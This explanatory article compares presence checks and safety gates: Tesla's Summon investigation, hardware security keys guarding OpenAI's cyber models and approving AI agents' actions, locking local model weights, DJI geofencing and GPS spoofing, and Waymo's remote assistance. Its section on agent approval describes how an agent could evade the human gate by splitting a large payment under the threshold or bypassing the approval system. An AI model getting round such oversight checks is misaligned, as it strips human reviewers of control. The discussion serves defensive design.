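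NHTSA closed the case on 3 April 2026. Its closing document, *ODI Resume* (2026), counts 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, with no injuries or deaths. None of the incidents involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or left a car needing a tow. The agency put the incident rate at a fraction of 1% of "millions" of sessions. If there were at least two million, the rate was no more than about one in 12,600. However, the count relies on complaints to Tesla and the agency, so it probably misses some scraped bumpers. The exact number of sessions, which Tesla had asked NHTSA to keep confidential, is not public.

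In almost all the incidents, the car or the user failed to detect or respond properly to something nearby, typically early in a session. The cars most often hit parking gates, vehicles parked alongside and short bollards. NHTSA found that the users did not have a 360-degree view in the app. This made it hard to tell whether the car was about to hit something, for instance when it reversed close to an obstacle or kerb.

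That finding concerns what users could see. The closing document gives no measurement of the app's response time or the car's stopping distance. It also does not state whether a slow or lost connection contributed to any crash, although the agency's letter had named both as part of the alleged defect.

Tesla issued six over-the-air software updates during the investigation, and NHTSA published a table with the reason for each. Two made the car check its front camera more strictly, so that it would miss fewer blockages from snow or condensation. Two more switched off a supplementary blockage detector in garages and tunnels, where Tesla considered other methods more accurate. The remaining two improved the car's response to gates. None changed the app's connection, the view it gave the user or the delay between the user releasing the button and the car stopping.

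NHTSA closed the case because the incidents were rare and minor. It said that this did not mean it had found Summon free of safety-related defects, and it reserved the right to act later. The decision applied only to Summon. A month earlier, the agency had moved a separate investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system to a stage that typically precedes a recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

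### From letting go to standing still

Tesla warns in the manual that there may be a slight delay between releasing the button and the car stopping, depending on the quality of the connection. The car covers ground during that delay, as it does while the user is reacting. The total stopping distance is

d = v(t_react + t_app) + v²/(2a)

where v is the car's speed, t_react is the time the user takes to notice the danger and let go, t_app is the delay before the car begins to brake, and a is the rate at which it then slows down.

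The following figures are illustrative and do not come from Tesla or NHTSA. They assume the user takes one second to react and the car brakes at a moderate 4 metres per second squared.

| Speed | No app delay | Delay of 0.5 seconds | Delay of 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre per second (2.2 mph) | 1.1 m | 1.6 m | 3.1 m |
| 6 mph | 3.6 m | 4.9 m | 8.9 m |
| 8 mph | 5.2 m | 7.0 m | 12.3 m |

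At 8 mph, a delay of half a second adds 1.8 metres, more than the 1.6 metres the car needs for braking. The top row is closer to the crashes that NHTSA describes. A car reversing at one metre per second towards a bollard a metre away will hit it even with no app delay, because the car covers that metre while the user is still reacting. So a faster connection would not have prevented every crash of this kind. The car would have had to detect the bollard, or the user would have had to see it before pressing the button.

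Tesla raised the limit to 8 mph about six weeks after NHTSA closed the case. Under the assumptions above, with a half-second delay, the higher speed adds about two metres to the stopping distance. A car at 8 mph also has 78% more kinetic energy in a collision than one at 6 mph, so the earlier record of no injuries is weaker evidence that the faster version is safe. Electrek reports that the faster version can also process its surroundings and react more quickly, which could offset some of the added risk.

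### Near the car but not supervising it

Tesla's design lets the car move only while the phone is in range and the user is pressing the button. Unless those checks malfunctioned, the crashes happened while both conditions held or just after one lapsed. The users had permission to move the car but weren't necessarily supervising it effectively.

Some users could not see enough. Even a user who watched the screen closely may have had no view of the bollard behind the car. A shorter range would probably help, because the user could look at the bollard directly. A fuller camera view in the app would probably help too. NHTSA has not published the users' distances from their cars, so its findings don't show whether the six-metre limit prevents crashes that the 85-metre limit allows.

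NHTSA also describes two crashes in snowy car parks, where snow partly or fully covered the forward-facing cameras. The cars did not detect the blockage and ran into unoccupied parked vehicles. The app showed the obstructed view, but neither user told the car to stop or pause. In another incident, a car failed to yield to a gate arm across the exit lane of a garage, and again the user gave no command. A shorter app delay would have made no difference in these three incidents, because no user sent a stop command.

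The held button could not catch this kind of lapse. It detects a user's collapse because the thumb comes off the screen, but a distracted user can keep pressing without thinking, so the car keeps receiving permission. To check for supervision, the app would need evidence that the user was looking at the car and understood what it was about to do, and neither the phone's position nor the pressure of a thumb provides that.

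These three incidents don't show how often users fail to intervene, or that supervision is useless, because a user who lets go in time has no crash to report and so doesn't appear in NHTSA's count. The agency asked Tesla how many sessions involved automatic braking to avoid a collision, but not how many times users stopped the car themselves. Without that number, nobody outside Tesla can estimate how many crashes users prevented by releasing the button.

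Tesla's stricter camera checks address the snow crashes more directly. The car itself checks whether its cameras have a clear view, instead of relying on the user to notice that one is covered, so the check doesn't depend on where the user is standing or looking. But it detects only the problem Tesla programmed it to detect. For other hazards, such as a low kerb or an object hanging from a garage ceiling, Tesla still tells users to watch the car and be ready to let go of the button.

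## Hardware keys for AI models and agents

A security key is a device, often no bigger than a USB stick, that stores secret keys and answers a challenge when someone touches it. The touch is a presence check, like the held button in Tesla's app, but it lasts only a moment. Companies now use security keys to control who can sign in to powerful AI models, and to make a person approve the actions of an *AI agent* (a program that carries out tasks on its own) before it takes them. A security key can also help lock a model stored on the user's computer.

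### Signing in to OpenAI's cyber models

OpenAI gives its most permissive cybersecurity models only to approved users, because the same abilities help attackers and defenders. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removes some safeguards from OpenAI's general models for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained for tasks such as turning a software flaw into a working attack. A stolen Red account would be valuable to a criminal. On OpenAI's internal test, the Red model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of requests about advanced attack techniques, while the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% even with Blue access.

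In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* announced an optional setting that disables passwords and requires *passkeys*, which are secret keys that sign a login challenge. From 1 June, individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, had to turn this setting on to use the most capable cyber models. They could use either a physical key or a passkey held in software.

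On 10 August, OpenAI removed that choice for individual Daybreak accounts, announcing that all of them would have to adopt hardware security keys from 1 September 2026. The key can be any brand that follows the common standard. Other ChatGPT users who turn on the setting can still use software passkeys, so OpenAI's general help page, *Advanced Account Security*, describes a physical key as optional.

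A member without a hardware key can still use ChatGPT but returns to the standard level of model access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Not having a key therefore blocks access only to the cyber models.

The rule may not apply to everyone with access. In April, OpenAI let organisations instead declare that their own sign-in systems resisted phishing, and its August announcement mentions only individual accounts. Yubico (2026), which makes the YubiKey security key, confirmed on 1 September that the rule had taken effect, but described it as covering all members of the programme, which is broader than OpenAI's wording.

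The main benefit of hardware keys is protection against fake login pages. Under W3C's *Web Authentication*, the web standard for passkeys, each credential works only for the website that registered it. A user who lands on an imitation of OpenAI's site can give away a password, but the security key has no credential for that address. *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*, from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the passkey standards, adds that nobody can remotely copy the credential from a physical key. Software passkeys also resist fake pages, but many synchronise through a cloud account that an attacker could break into.

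The key offers less protection once the user has signed in. Malware that takes over an open session does not need the key again until the session ends. OpenAI shortens sessions to limit this exposure and lets users end them remotely, but it does not publish how long they last. The key also cannot stop an approved member from signing in and letting someone else use the session. OpenAI relies on identity checks, monitoring and legal undertakings to deter that.

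### Losing the key

OpenAI requires at least two sign-in methods, so a user who loses one can sign in with another. A user who loses all of them needs a recovery key, which is a secret saved during setup rather than a physical key. Each recovery key works once, and OpenAI unlocks the account 48 hours after the user enters it. A user who has also lost the recovery keys may lose the account permanently.

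OpenAI's support staff cannot reset the password or remove the setting. For ordinary accounts with a second login step, OpenAI lets the user log in once by email after support has verified them. The stricter rule prevents a common way around strong sign-in, in which a criminal who controls someone's email or phone number uses it to recover the account.

Hardware keys can lock out honest users at bad times. A researcher who leaves a laptop bag on a train with both keys inside could lose two days in the middle of investigating a break-in. Keeping the second key in another building avoids this, but the researcher has to remember where it is.

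An attacker can also target the recovery keys, which need no touch. Someone who photographs a printed one can begin the recovery process without either physical key. The 48-hour wait gives the owner some time to notice, and replacing the recovery keys cancels the old ones. An alert when a recovery begins would make the delay much more useful, but OpenAI's help page does not mention whether the owner receives one.

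### Asking a person to release an agent's action

A login check cannot show whether the user wanted each action an agent later takes with the account. In March 2026, Yubico, together with IBM and the identity company Auth0, promoted a design in which an agent can do routine work alone but needs a person with a security key for high-risk actions. Naveen Kaul of IBM Consulting, writing with Yubico, describes the steps.

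First, an agent running on IBM's watsonx software proposes an action, such as paying a supplier. A policy engine then checks the proposal against the company's rules. It might allow small payments but stop transfers above a set amount, payments to new recipients, or changes to important software.

If an agent's action needs approval, Auth0's system sends a request to a named person through a separate channel, usually on a different device from the one the agent is using. The request describes the action, for example a transfer of $500,000 to a particular vendor. The person reviews the details and either rejects the request or approves it by touching a YubiKey. The key responds to a cryptographic challenge, and the action goes ahead once the system has verified the response.

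Kaul does not explain what happens if nobody replies. If the action waits, the gate fails closed, which suits a payment to a new supplier but is less suitable in an emergency. Kaul's list of actions needing approval includes security measures that could affect whether a system stays available, such as disconnecting a server during an attack. If the approver is asleep, the attacker stays connected to the server until someone replies.

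The design also depends on parts that the YubiKey does not control. If the policy requires approval only for payments above $10,000, an agent could send $500,000 as 51 payments of less than $10,000 each without triggering a request, unless the policy also counts the running total. And if the bank accepts the agent's ordinary password for a large transfer, the agent can skip the approval system. The bank, or another system that the agent cannot bypass, has to refuse any large payment that arrives without a valid approval. Albert Biketi, product chief at Yubico, calls hardware proof without such enforcement "a signature with no enforcement point".

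Kaul and Yubico describe an architecture and give no results from a company using it. They claim that the touch proves the approver is physically present, ties the approval to a verified identity, and prevents replay and remote manipulation. The replay claim is sound if each challenge is new. The other claims need qualification, because a touch identifies a key more reliably than it identifies a person, and an attacker may be able to change the request without tampering with the key.

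### What the July 2026 firmware added

Yubico released YubiKey firmware 5.8 on 21 July 2026. It supports the FIDO Alliance's *Client to Authenticator Protocol v2.3* (2025), the standard for messages between a computer and a security key. It also includes a preview of a signing extension, which matters more for agents because it lets the key sign the text of a request directly.

An ordinary login signature has the form

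s = Sign(A ‖ SHA-256(C))

The symbol ‖ means that the key joins two pieces of data before signing them. The browser creates C, a record containing the challenge and the website's address, and SHA-256 reduces it to a short fingerprint. A comes from the security key and includes a mark showing whether someone touched the key.

A company can use this signature to approve a payment by recording which challenge belonged to it. But an auditor cannot tell from the signature and challenge alone what the person approved, and has to trust the company's record unless the company built the challenge from the payment details. The March design presumably relied on signatures of this kind, because it appeared four months before the new firmware.

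With the extension, the signature is

s = Sign(m)

where m can be the whole payment order. Changing the amount from $500 to $500,000 would invalidate the signature, and an auditor can check this without the company's records. Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* explains that other software can verify the result too, because the key signs the input unaltered. The extension uses a separate secret key from the one for logging in.

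When the key signs only m, the signature no longer includes A, so it carries no record of a touch and does not by itself prove that anyone was in the room. Yubico's programming guide shows that a developer sets the rules on touch and user verification for each signing key pair, so whoever checks the signature needs reliable evidence of the rule that applied to that pair. *Add "sign" extension*, Lundberg's proposal behind the feature, even lists "possibly unattended" security keys among its intended uses.

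The extension is also unfinished. Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics* says the extension will probably change before the standard is final, and labels some of the related code experimental. *Passkey Signing* (Delitz, 2026) reported in September that no stable browser supported it, although developers could try it through Yubico's tools. YubiKeys certified to the US government's FIPS standard remain on the earlier firmware, according to Yubico's launch announcement, so organisations that must use certified keys cannot yet adopt the extension.

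Yubico's *Beyond the login* suggests requiring a person to touch a hardware key before an agent changes the structure of a live database. An article on the FIDO Alliance's website goes further and treats the touch as proof that the person consciously authorised that specific change. The signature can prove which change the key signed, but not what the person saw or understood.

### What a touch proves

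A correct answer from a key that requires a touch is strong evidence that someone touched it after the challenge arrived, but it does not show who. It could have been a colleague touching a key left in a laptop, or a thief who stole the key. Also requiring a PIN or fingerprint makes such misuse harder, though people can share PINs.

Touching a security key also does not show that the person is near the AI system. A person in London can use a key to approve an action by an agent in a data centre in Oregon, which is what a company with remote staff wants. Remote-desktop software can also pass a challenge from a distant computer to a key in the user's hand.

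One of the two YubiKeys in the bundle that OpenAI offers its users is a tiny key designed to stay in the laptop. This is convenient, and it still stops a remote attacker, who cannot touch the key. But a thief who takes the laptop also gets the key. The key would be useless as the token for a proximity gate on that laptop, since it would always be nearby.

The person may also see a false request. A YubiKey has no screen, so its owner reads the details on a phone or computer. Malware on that device could display a $500 payment while sending a $500,000 order to the key. With the signing extension, the key would then produce a valid signature for the larger payment. A separate approval device helps if the malware is only on the agent's computer, but not if it is on the device showing the request. A token with its own trusted display would let the person check the amount before touching the token.

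Even an accurate request protects nobody if the approver does not read it. Suppose a company's agents send one manager 100 requests a day, and one in 2,000 is harmful. The manager will see a harmful request about once every 20 working days, after approving about 2,000 harmless ones. Spending 30 seconds on each request would take 50 minutes a day, but a manager in a hurry can touch the key in one second and produce the same signature. Tesla's snow crashes involved a similar lapse in supervision.

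Kaul argues for asking for approval only for defined categories of risky action, which should leave more time for each request. These categories are hard to choose. A higher payment threshold means fewer interruptions but lets larger harmful payments through without review, while a lower one may train people to approve by habit. A company could make the approver type the amount, or require a second person for the largest payments. These steps don't ensure good judgement, but they prevent a single absent-minded touch of the key from approving the payment.

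### Signing in with a nearby phone

Phone sign-in adds a rough proximity check to the presence check. The FIDO Alliance (2024) gives a smartphone as an example of a separate device that can answer login requests, and many people keep passkeys on their phones. To sign in on a laptop, the user scans a QR code on the laptop's screen, which contains a one-time secret. The phone then broadcasts a short encrypted Bluetooth message, which the laptop must receive before the login can continue.

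The two devices combine the QR secret with data from the Bluetooth message to set up an encrypted connection, usually through an internet server. The website's challenge travels to the phone over that connection. The user unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the phone returns the signed answer.

The Bluetooth step blocks an otherwise easy attack. A criminal in another country could open a real login page, copy its QR code onto a fake page, and persuade a victim to scan it. The victim's approval would then sign in the criminal's computer, except that the computer is too far away to receive the phone's Bluetooth signal, so the login fails.

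But the laptop only checks that it received the message, not how long the message took to arrive. An accomplice near the victim, or malware using the Bluetooth radio in the victim's own laptop, could pick up the message and forward it to the criminal's computer. Relay attacks on cars exploited the same weakness. The criminal also has to get the victim to scan the code and approve the login, so the attack takes more work than copying a password.

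Bluetooth can reach through walls, so a successful check does not prove that the phone is on the same desk, even without a relay attack. A criminal in the next room might not need a relay. The check also happens only at sign-in, so the user can carry the phone home while the laptop stays logged in. If Bluetooth is switched off or jammed, this method denies access and the user needs another way to sign in.

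A passkey that synchronises between phones does not meet OpenAI's hardware rule for individual Daybreak users, so they give up this proximity check when they switch to a physical key. They lose little, because a key plugged into a laptop must be physically present to respond, and a key tapped against a phone must be within a few centimetres, unless someone has set up a relay.

### Models stored on the user's computer

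OpenAI's cyber models run on the company's servers, so a user who fails the login check can't use them. A model on the user's own computer is harder to control, because the user could delete code that only checks whether someone has touched the hardware token. The token therefore has to supply something the model can't run without, such as the key that decrypts its parameters (*weights*).

Yubico's firmware guide describes a YubiKey function that produces an unpredictable value for each credential, from which a program can derive an encryption key. Firmware version 5.8 can produce this value while creating the credential, which saves the user a second touch. Yubico suggests using the function to encrypt files, and a program could encrypt a file of model weights the same way. Someone who copied the encrypted file but didn't have the YubiKey would be unable to use it.

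The protection ends when an ordinary computer decrypts the file, because the owner can then copy the weights from memory. Unplugging the token does not erase them, so the model keeps running.

*Trusted execution environments* are meant to close this gap. These are protected areas of a processor whose memory other programs, including the operating system, cannot normally read. The model's publisher sends the weights in encrypted form. The protected area then produces an attestation, a signed statement identifying the chip and the software loaded inside it. If the publisher recognises both, it sends the decryption key in a form only that protected area can open. The protected area decrypts the weights internally and outputs only the model's answers.

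The protected area has to be large, because a model with seven billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, occupies 14 gigabytes. A YubiKey can hold the secret that unlocks the model but cannot hold or run the model. If a separate graphics chip does the calculations, it needs protection too, or the owner can read the weights as they move to the chip. The owner also has unlimited time to attack the hardware and needs to succeed only once.

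The publisher can instead alter the weights so that the model works well only on certain hardware. In 2024, Clifford and colleagues tested this with the hardware fingerprints already described and with models that resist *quantisation*, the rounding of weights to fit a model on cheaper machines. A 4-bit format, for example, allows only 16 values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, evenly spaced values are about 0.13 apart. Adding a few weights as large as 100 would increase the spacing to about 13, and rounding would then erase most differences among the other weights. This example is simplified to show the principle, and a thief could defeat this version by storing the large weights separately.

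Clifford and colleagues found that their locks added negligible computation and delay on authorised hardware while making the models much less usable elsewhere. They aimed to make theft inconvenient, and a thief with enough computing power may still be able to retrain the model or run it without rounding. A hardware lock also checks only the machine, so the owner would still need a token or password to keep out someone who steals an authorised laptop.

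Losing the token is more serious for a local model than for an online account, because no website can restore access. The usual remedy is to encrypt the weights with one key, K, and store two encrypted copies of K beside them, one for the main token and one for a backup, so that either token can unlock the model. But someone who finds a lost main token and has an old copy of the file can also unlock the model, even after the owner has deleted that token's copy of K from the laptop.

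A server can fix this by holding part of the secret. For each token, it stores

K_server = K ⊕ K_token

where K_token is the secret value that the token produces and ⊕ combines two strings of bits so that applying the same string twice restores the original. The protected area recovers K by combining the two parts, and neither part reveals K alone. If the owner reports the main token lost, the server deletes its part for that token and keeps the one for the backup. The finder can no longer recover K, provided that nobody saved it earlier. The price is that the laptop now needs a connection each time it loads the model, and an owner on a plane with the right token in hand may be locked out.

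## DJI's drone geofencing

A *geofence* is a boundary on a map that changes what a device may do inside or outside it. It needs no token, because permission depends on the device's own location. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, introduced geofencing in 2013 to keep careless pilots away from airports and other sensitive sites. Between 2024 and 2026 it stopped enforcing these limits in most of the world, and its drones now only warn the pilot.

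A DJI drone calculated its position from satellite signals and compared it with a map of no-fly zones (Leswing, *Why Your Drone Can’t Fly Near Airports Anymore*, 2015). *DJI Blocks Drone Flights in Washington DC After White House Crash* (Crowe, 2015) describes an update that added a list of forbidden coordinates to the drone's computer. The drone could then check its position against the list without contacting DJI.

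### At the boundary

DJI's *Airport GEO Zones* describes the restricted zones around an airport. Drones could not fly in a rectangle 1.2 kilometres wide that ran the length of the runway and three kilometres past each end. Beyond the rectangle, drones could fly no higher than 60 metres, and further out no higher than 150 metres. DJI also closed a larger oval around the runway by default, but let pilots unlock it.

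According to DJI's April 2025 manual for the Matrice 4, a drone for professional users, the motors would not start if the drone was on the ground inside a forbidden zone (DJI, 2025). If the drone flew towards a zone, it slowed down and hovered near the boundary. A buffer about 20 metres wide surrounded each zone, and a drone that took off inside the buffer could only fly away from the zone.

If the drone was already flying inside the zone, a 100-second countdown began on the pilot's screen, and then the drone landed. The pilot could steer it sideways during the descent, for example to avoid a pond, but could not make it climb. A flying drone cannot fail closed by cutting its motors, because it would fall. The countdown gave the pilot time to find a landing place, but a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers a kilometre in 100 seconds, most of the width of the strip around a runway.

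### Unlocking a zone

In its published answers to users' questions, DJI rejected unconditional limits based on location. It had found that almost every area that seemed suitable for such a limit had authorised operators who needed to fly there. For instance, an airline might want to inspect its own aircraft with a drone.

In the less sensitive areas, which DJI called authorisation zones, pilots could unlock the drone themselves after verifying their account with a phone number or, in the early version, a credit card. DJI left pilots to judge whether the flight was legal. Verification mainly made the pilot traceable, because DJI's verification partner could give the phone or card details to investigators. According to DJI's *Unlock Flyzone Sample*, a guide for app developers, the restriction returned on several professional models whenever the drone restarted.

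For the most sensitive areas, pilots had to apply to DJI, wait for its staff to review the request, and then load the licence onto the drone. Once a drone entered a zone unlocked by the licence, it could not fly out again, so a drone that had taken off outside the zone could not return to its starting point.

### Losing the controller

A DJI drone records its position at take-off, and if it loses its controller's radio signal, it returns to that point and lands. A low battery triggers the same manoeuvre. This is a better default for an aircraft than hovering until the battery runs out, but it depends on the drone measuring its position accurately. If the measured position becomes wrong by a kilometre during the flight, the drone will head for a spot a kilometre from home, and a pilot without a radio link cannot correct it.

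Jamming the control link usually sends the drone back to its pilot. Jamming the satellite signals as well removes its main means of navigation. The Matrice 4 can then hold its position using ground-facing cameras. If the cameras don't work, for example in the dark, the drone drifts with the wind and cannot hover or brake automatically.

### Finding a position from satellites

Each navigation satellite continuously broadcasts its own position and the time. The drone's receiver notes when each signal arrives and multiplies the apparent travel time by the speed of light. Because the receiver's inexpensive clock is slightly wrong, all the resulting distances are wrong by the same amount:

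ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + vb

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance to satellite i, sᵢ is that satellite's position, x is the drone's position, b is the drone's clock error and v is the speed of light. The drone has to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the clock error, so it needs signals from at least four satellites. A one-microsecond error in a signal's arrival time changes that measured distance by 300 metres.

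Satellite navigation signals travel only from satellite to receiver, so the receiver cannot send a challenge and time the reply, as distance bounding requires. The operators of GPS and Galileo, the American and European systems, publish the format of their open civilian signals so that any company can build a receiver. Anyone can therefore also build a transmitter that imitates these signals.

GPS signals are also extremely weak. After travelling more than 20,000 kilometres, they reach the ground with a power of roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts. With a clear line of sight, noise from a one-watt jammer ten kilometres away would arrive about 16,000 times stronger. Receivers can detect signals much weaker than the noise, but a strong or close enough jammer will overwhelm them.

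*Spoofing* means sending false signals that the receiver accepts as genuine. The spoofer chooses a false position, calculates when each satellite's signal would arrive there, and transmits imitations with that timing. If the imitations are stronger than the real signals, the receiver may lock onto them and compute the false position.

### Spoofing a drone in flight and on the ground

In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin tested GPS spoofing on a small helicopter drone at White Sands in New Mexico. The drone was hovering on autopilot about 620 metres from the spoofer. The researchers first matched their false signals to the genuine ones, then changed them so that the drone appeared to be rising. The autopilot corrected for the apparent climb, and the drone dropped towards the ground until a safety pilot took over.

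Lin Huang and Qing Yang, of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, attacked DJI's geofence with inexpensive software-controlled radio equipment and presented the results at the DEF CON conference in August 2015. They placed a Phantom 3 inside a no-fly zone, where it would not take off. It took off after they sent it false signals for a location outside the zone. They also sent a flying drone a false position inside a no-fly zone, and it landed.

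A pilot can falsify a drone's location to hide its entry into a forbidden zone, and an attacker can ground a lawful drone by making it appear to be at an airport. The 2015 demonstration used one model, so it gives no success rate for later drones.

A drone can detect crude spoofing by comparing its satellite position with its motion sensor readings, since it cannot have moved 30 kilometres in a second. This check is less useful when someone switches the drone on, because the owner may have driven it 30 kilometres since the last flight.

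### What authentication adds

Since July 2025, Galileo has offered a free service that lets receivers check whether the data in its open signals are genuine. The satellite adds to its message a short code computed with a secret key, then publishes the key about half a minute later. The receiver stores the message and the code, waits for the key, and uses it to check that the code matches the message. It also verifies that the key belongs to a series that Galileo's operators have signed. A forger who waits for the key is too late, provided the receiver's clock is accurate enough for it to confirm that the message arrived before the key was published.

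This stops an attacker from inventing satellite data, but it doesn't prove that the signal came straight from the satellite. An attacker could receive genuine signals at an airport and relay them to a drone elsewhere. All the signals would arrive late by the same amount, which the receiver would treat as an error in its own clock. It would then compute the position of the attacker's antenna at the airport.

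The receiver could detect the relay if it already knew the time precisely. Relaying a signal over 30 kilometres takes at least 100 microseconds, but a clock that runs fast or slow by one part in a million drifts by that much in 100 seconds. Galileo has designed a separate service with encrypted timing codes to make the timing harder to fake. Neither service prevents jamming or protects a drone that still accepts unauthenticated GPS signals when the Galileo check fails.

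### Old maps and missing signals

The geofence could also fail without an attacker if its map was out of date. In November 2015, DJI began adding live data on temporary restrictions, such as those over forest fires and sports stadiums during events. Hunterbrook's *CHINA’S DJI, WORLD’S LARGEST DRONE MANUFACTURER, NO LONGER BLOCKS FLIGHTS OVER AIRPORTS* quotes the trade site DroneXL as explaining that the drone needed an internet connection before the flight to receive new restrictions. If a fire began after the last update, the drone could take off over it. An out-of-date map could also keep a drone on the ground after a restriction had ended.

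Even an up-to-date map did not always match the law. DJI warned that its boundaries could differ from the official ones for technical reasons or out of caution. In the United States, DJI left heliports, seaplane bases and private airstrips out of the zones that blocked take-off, although some of them triggered a warning.

DJI's geofence failed open when a drone had no satellite signal. The drone could cross a boundary undetected, and DJI's rule was that it would land once the signal returned. The Matrice 4 had a partial safeguard when it took off with a weak signal. It could climb no higher than 60 metres, or 3 metres in poor light if its infrared sensor was working, but there was no limit on distance. Once the drone had received a strong signal, the height limit stayed off until someone next switched the drone on, even if the signal weakened again.

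### From the White House to worldwide warnings

On 26 January 2015, a government employee who had reportedly been drinking crashed a DJI Phantom in the grounds of the White House. Two days later, Kedmey (2015) reported in *Drone maker disables flights over Washington D.C. after White House crash* that DJI would release an update blocking flights within 15.5 miles (25 kilometres) of central Washington. DJI called the update mandatory, but most owners could decline it and miss only later features.

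DJI's *Important Notice Regarding Phantom 2 Firmware v3.10* (2015), published on 6 February, suspended the update and told owners who had installed it to go back to the previous version immediately. Engadget's *DJI's drone safety upgrade rolled back after 'flight behavior' issues* (2015) mentions reports of drones flying in unexpected ways. DJI later restored the Washington zone in version 3.12.

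DJI began scaling back its geofencing in Europe in January 2024, when it started replacing its own zones with maps from national aviation authorities in ten countries, including Germany, France and the United Kingdom (DJI, 2024). European rules by then required manufacturers to let pilots download and see the official zones. On 13 January 2025, DJI made a similar change in the United States (DJI, 2025). Areas where DJI had blocked flight became "enhanced warning zones", where the app shows an alert that the pilot can dismiss. The pilot still needs legal permission to fly there.

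In November 2025, DJI (2025) announced the same change for "all remaining international markets" and said it would close its unlocking service in early 2026. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA and DJI collaborate to improve awareness* reports that in Europe, DJI drones with a European class label have relied only on official maps since January 2026. A European standard published in 2026 requires drones to warn the pilot before crossing a boundary but leaves geofencing optional, according to iTeh Standards' summary, *Aerospace series* (2026).

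DJI still appears to enforce flight limits in mainland China. *盗版 DJI RedFly App 网上叫卖*, an October 2026 report from the Chinese news site IT之家, describes a test in which an unmodified drone could not take off in a no-fly zone in Fuzhou.

### Was DJI right to remove the block?

DJI defended its US geofencing change by pointing to delays and map errors. US pilots could get instant approval to fly near many airports through an official automated system, but they still had to wait for DJI to review their request. The wait was hours or days, according to DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025), and emergency crews were among those affected. DJI had also based its airport zones on an international standard that did not always match American rules.

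These drawbacks were real, but they don't show that DJI had to remove the block. It could have adopted the official map and kept the motors locked inside forbidden zones. It could also have tried to make the drone accept official approvals automatically, although that would have required the authorities' cooperation.

DJI justified removing the block by saying that the law makes the pilot responsible and that regulators had never required geofencing. It denied that the change was related to a possible American ban on its products. It also said that similar changes in Europe had produced no evidence of greater risk, but it gave no figures. But Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) quotes Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, as saying there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety.

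DJI called the system an educational tool, not a means of enforcement. A former member of a counter-drone team, writing in Commercial UAV News, partly agreed, because determined pilots could unlock the drone or hack it. But the team had seen dozens of pilots switch their drones off and on, trying to work out why the motors would not start. The delay gave police time to find and talk to them before they took off. A warning that the pilot can dismiss gives police much less time.

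DJI also argued that the authorities now had *Remote ID*, a radio broadcast that identifies a drone in flight, somewhat like a number plate. It can help police find a pilot, but it doesn't stop the drone from taking off. The former team member doubted that owners of older drones would comply, and Engadget notes that pilots can switch Remote ID off on drones weighing less than 250 grams.

One of these light drones hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles on 9 January 2025 and damaged its wing. Critics cited the collision as a reason to keep the fence, but DJI did not remove the fence in the United States until four days later, and a temporary flight restriction was already in force over the fire. The collision therefore also shows that the fence was unreliable. The pilot later received 14 days in prison, 30 days of home detention and a $156,000 fine, according to DroneDJ.

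The change also weakened a defence that relied on spoofing. RNT Foundation's *DJI removes drone geofencing in U.S. endangering us all* (2025) reports that defenders had long used false signals to make a protected place look like an airport, so that DJI drones would not fly there. This may explain why phones near the Kremlin in 2016 showed their location as Vnukovo airport, almost 30 kilometres away. Such signals mislead every receiver in range, including those in cars and phones. On a DJI drone with the new software, a false airport position produces only a warning, although spoofing can still disrupt the drone's navigation.

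## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

A DJI drone compared its position with a stored map, so it could take off without waiting for a reply. Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers in several American cities without a driver, also make most decisions themselves, but in some situations a car sends a request to a remote worker and waits for the response. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited in the road.

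### Asking before crossing

When a traffic light goes dark, Waymo's software treats the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes the car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it should go. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's two robotaxi regulators, Waymo (2026) said that the cars wait for an answer, which usually comes promptly.

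Waymo's assistants advise the car but do not steer it. In a 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, wrote that the car stays in control and can reject the advice. The assistants reply in seconds on average, and the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

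A car that stays at a junction until someone answers its confirmation check is in effect waiting for permission, so the check fails closed. Waymo calls the answer advice.

The assistant can also give permission wrongly. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. Staff who hurry to clear a queue may make more of these mistakes.

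### The evening of 20 December

A fire at a substation caused the blackout. Smart Cities Dive reports that it began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power, according to the utility, PG&E. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area.

Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable trouble at dark signals in the first few hours. But the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) report that firefighters who reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it themselves. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or calling them back to their depots.

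Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area, an average of nearly two for each car there. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but people had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so dividing 1,593 by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted, so the count doesn't distinguish a two-minute pause from an hour-long obstruction.

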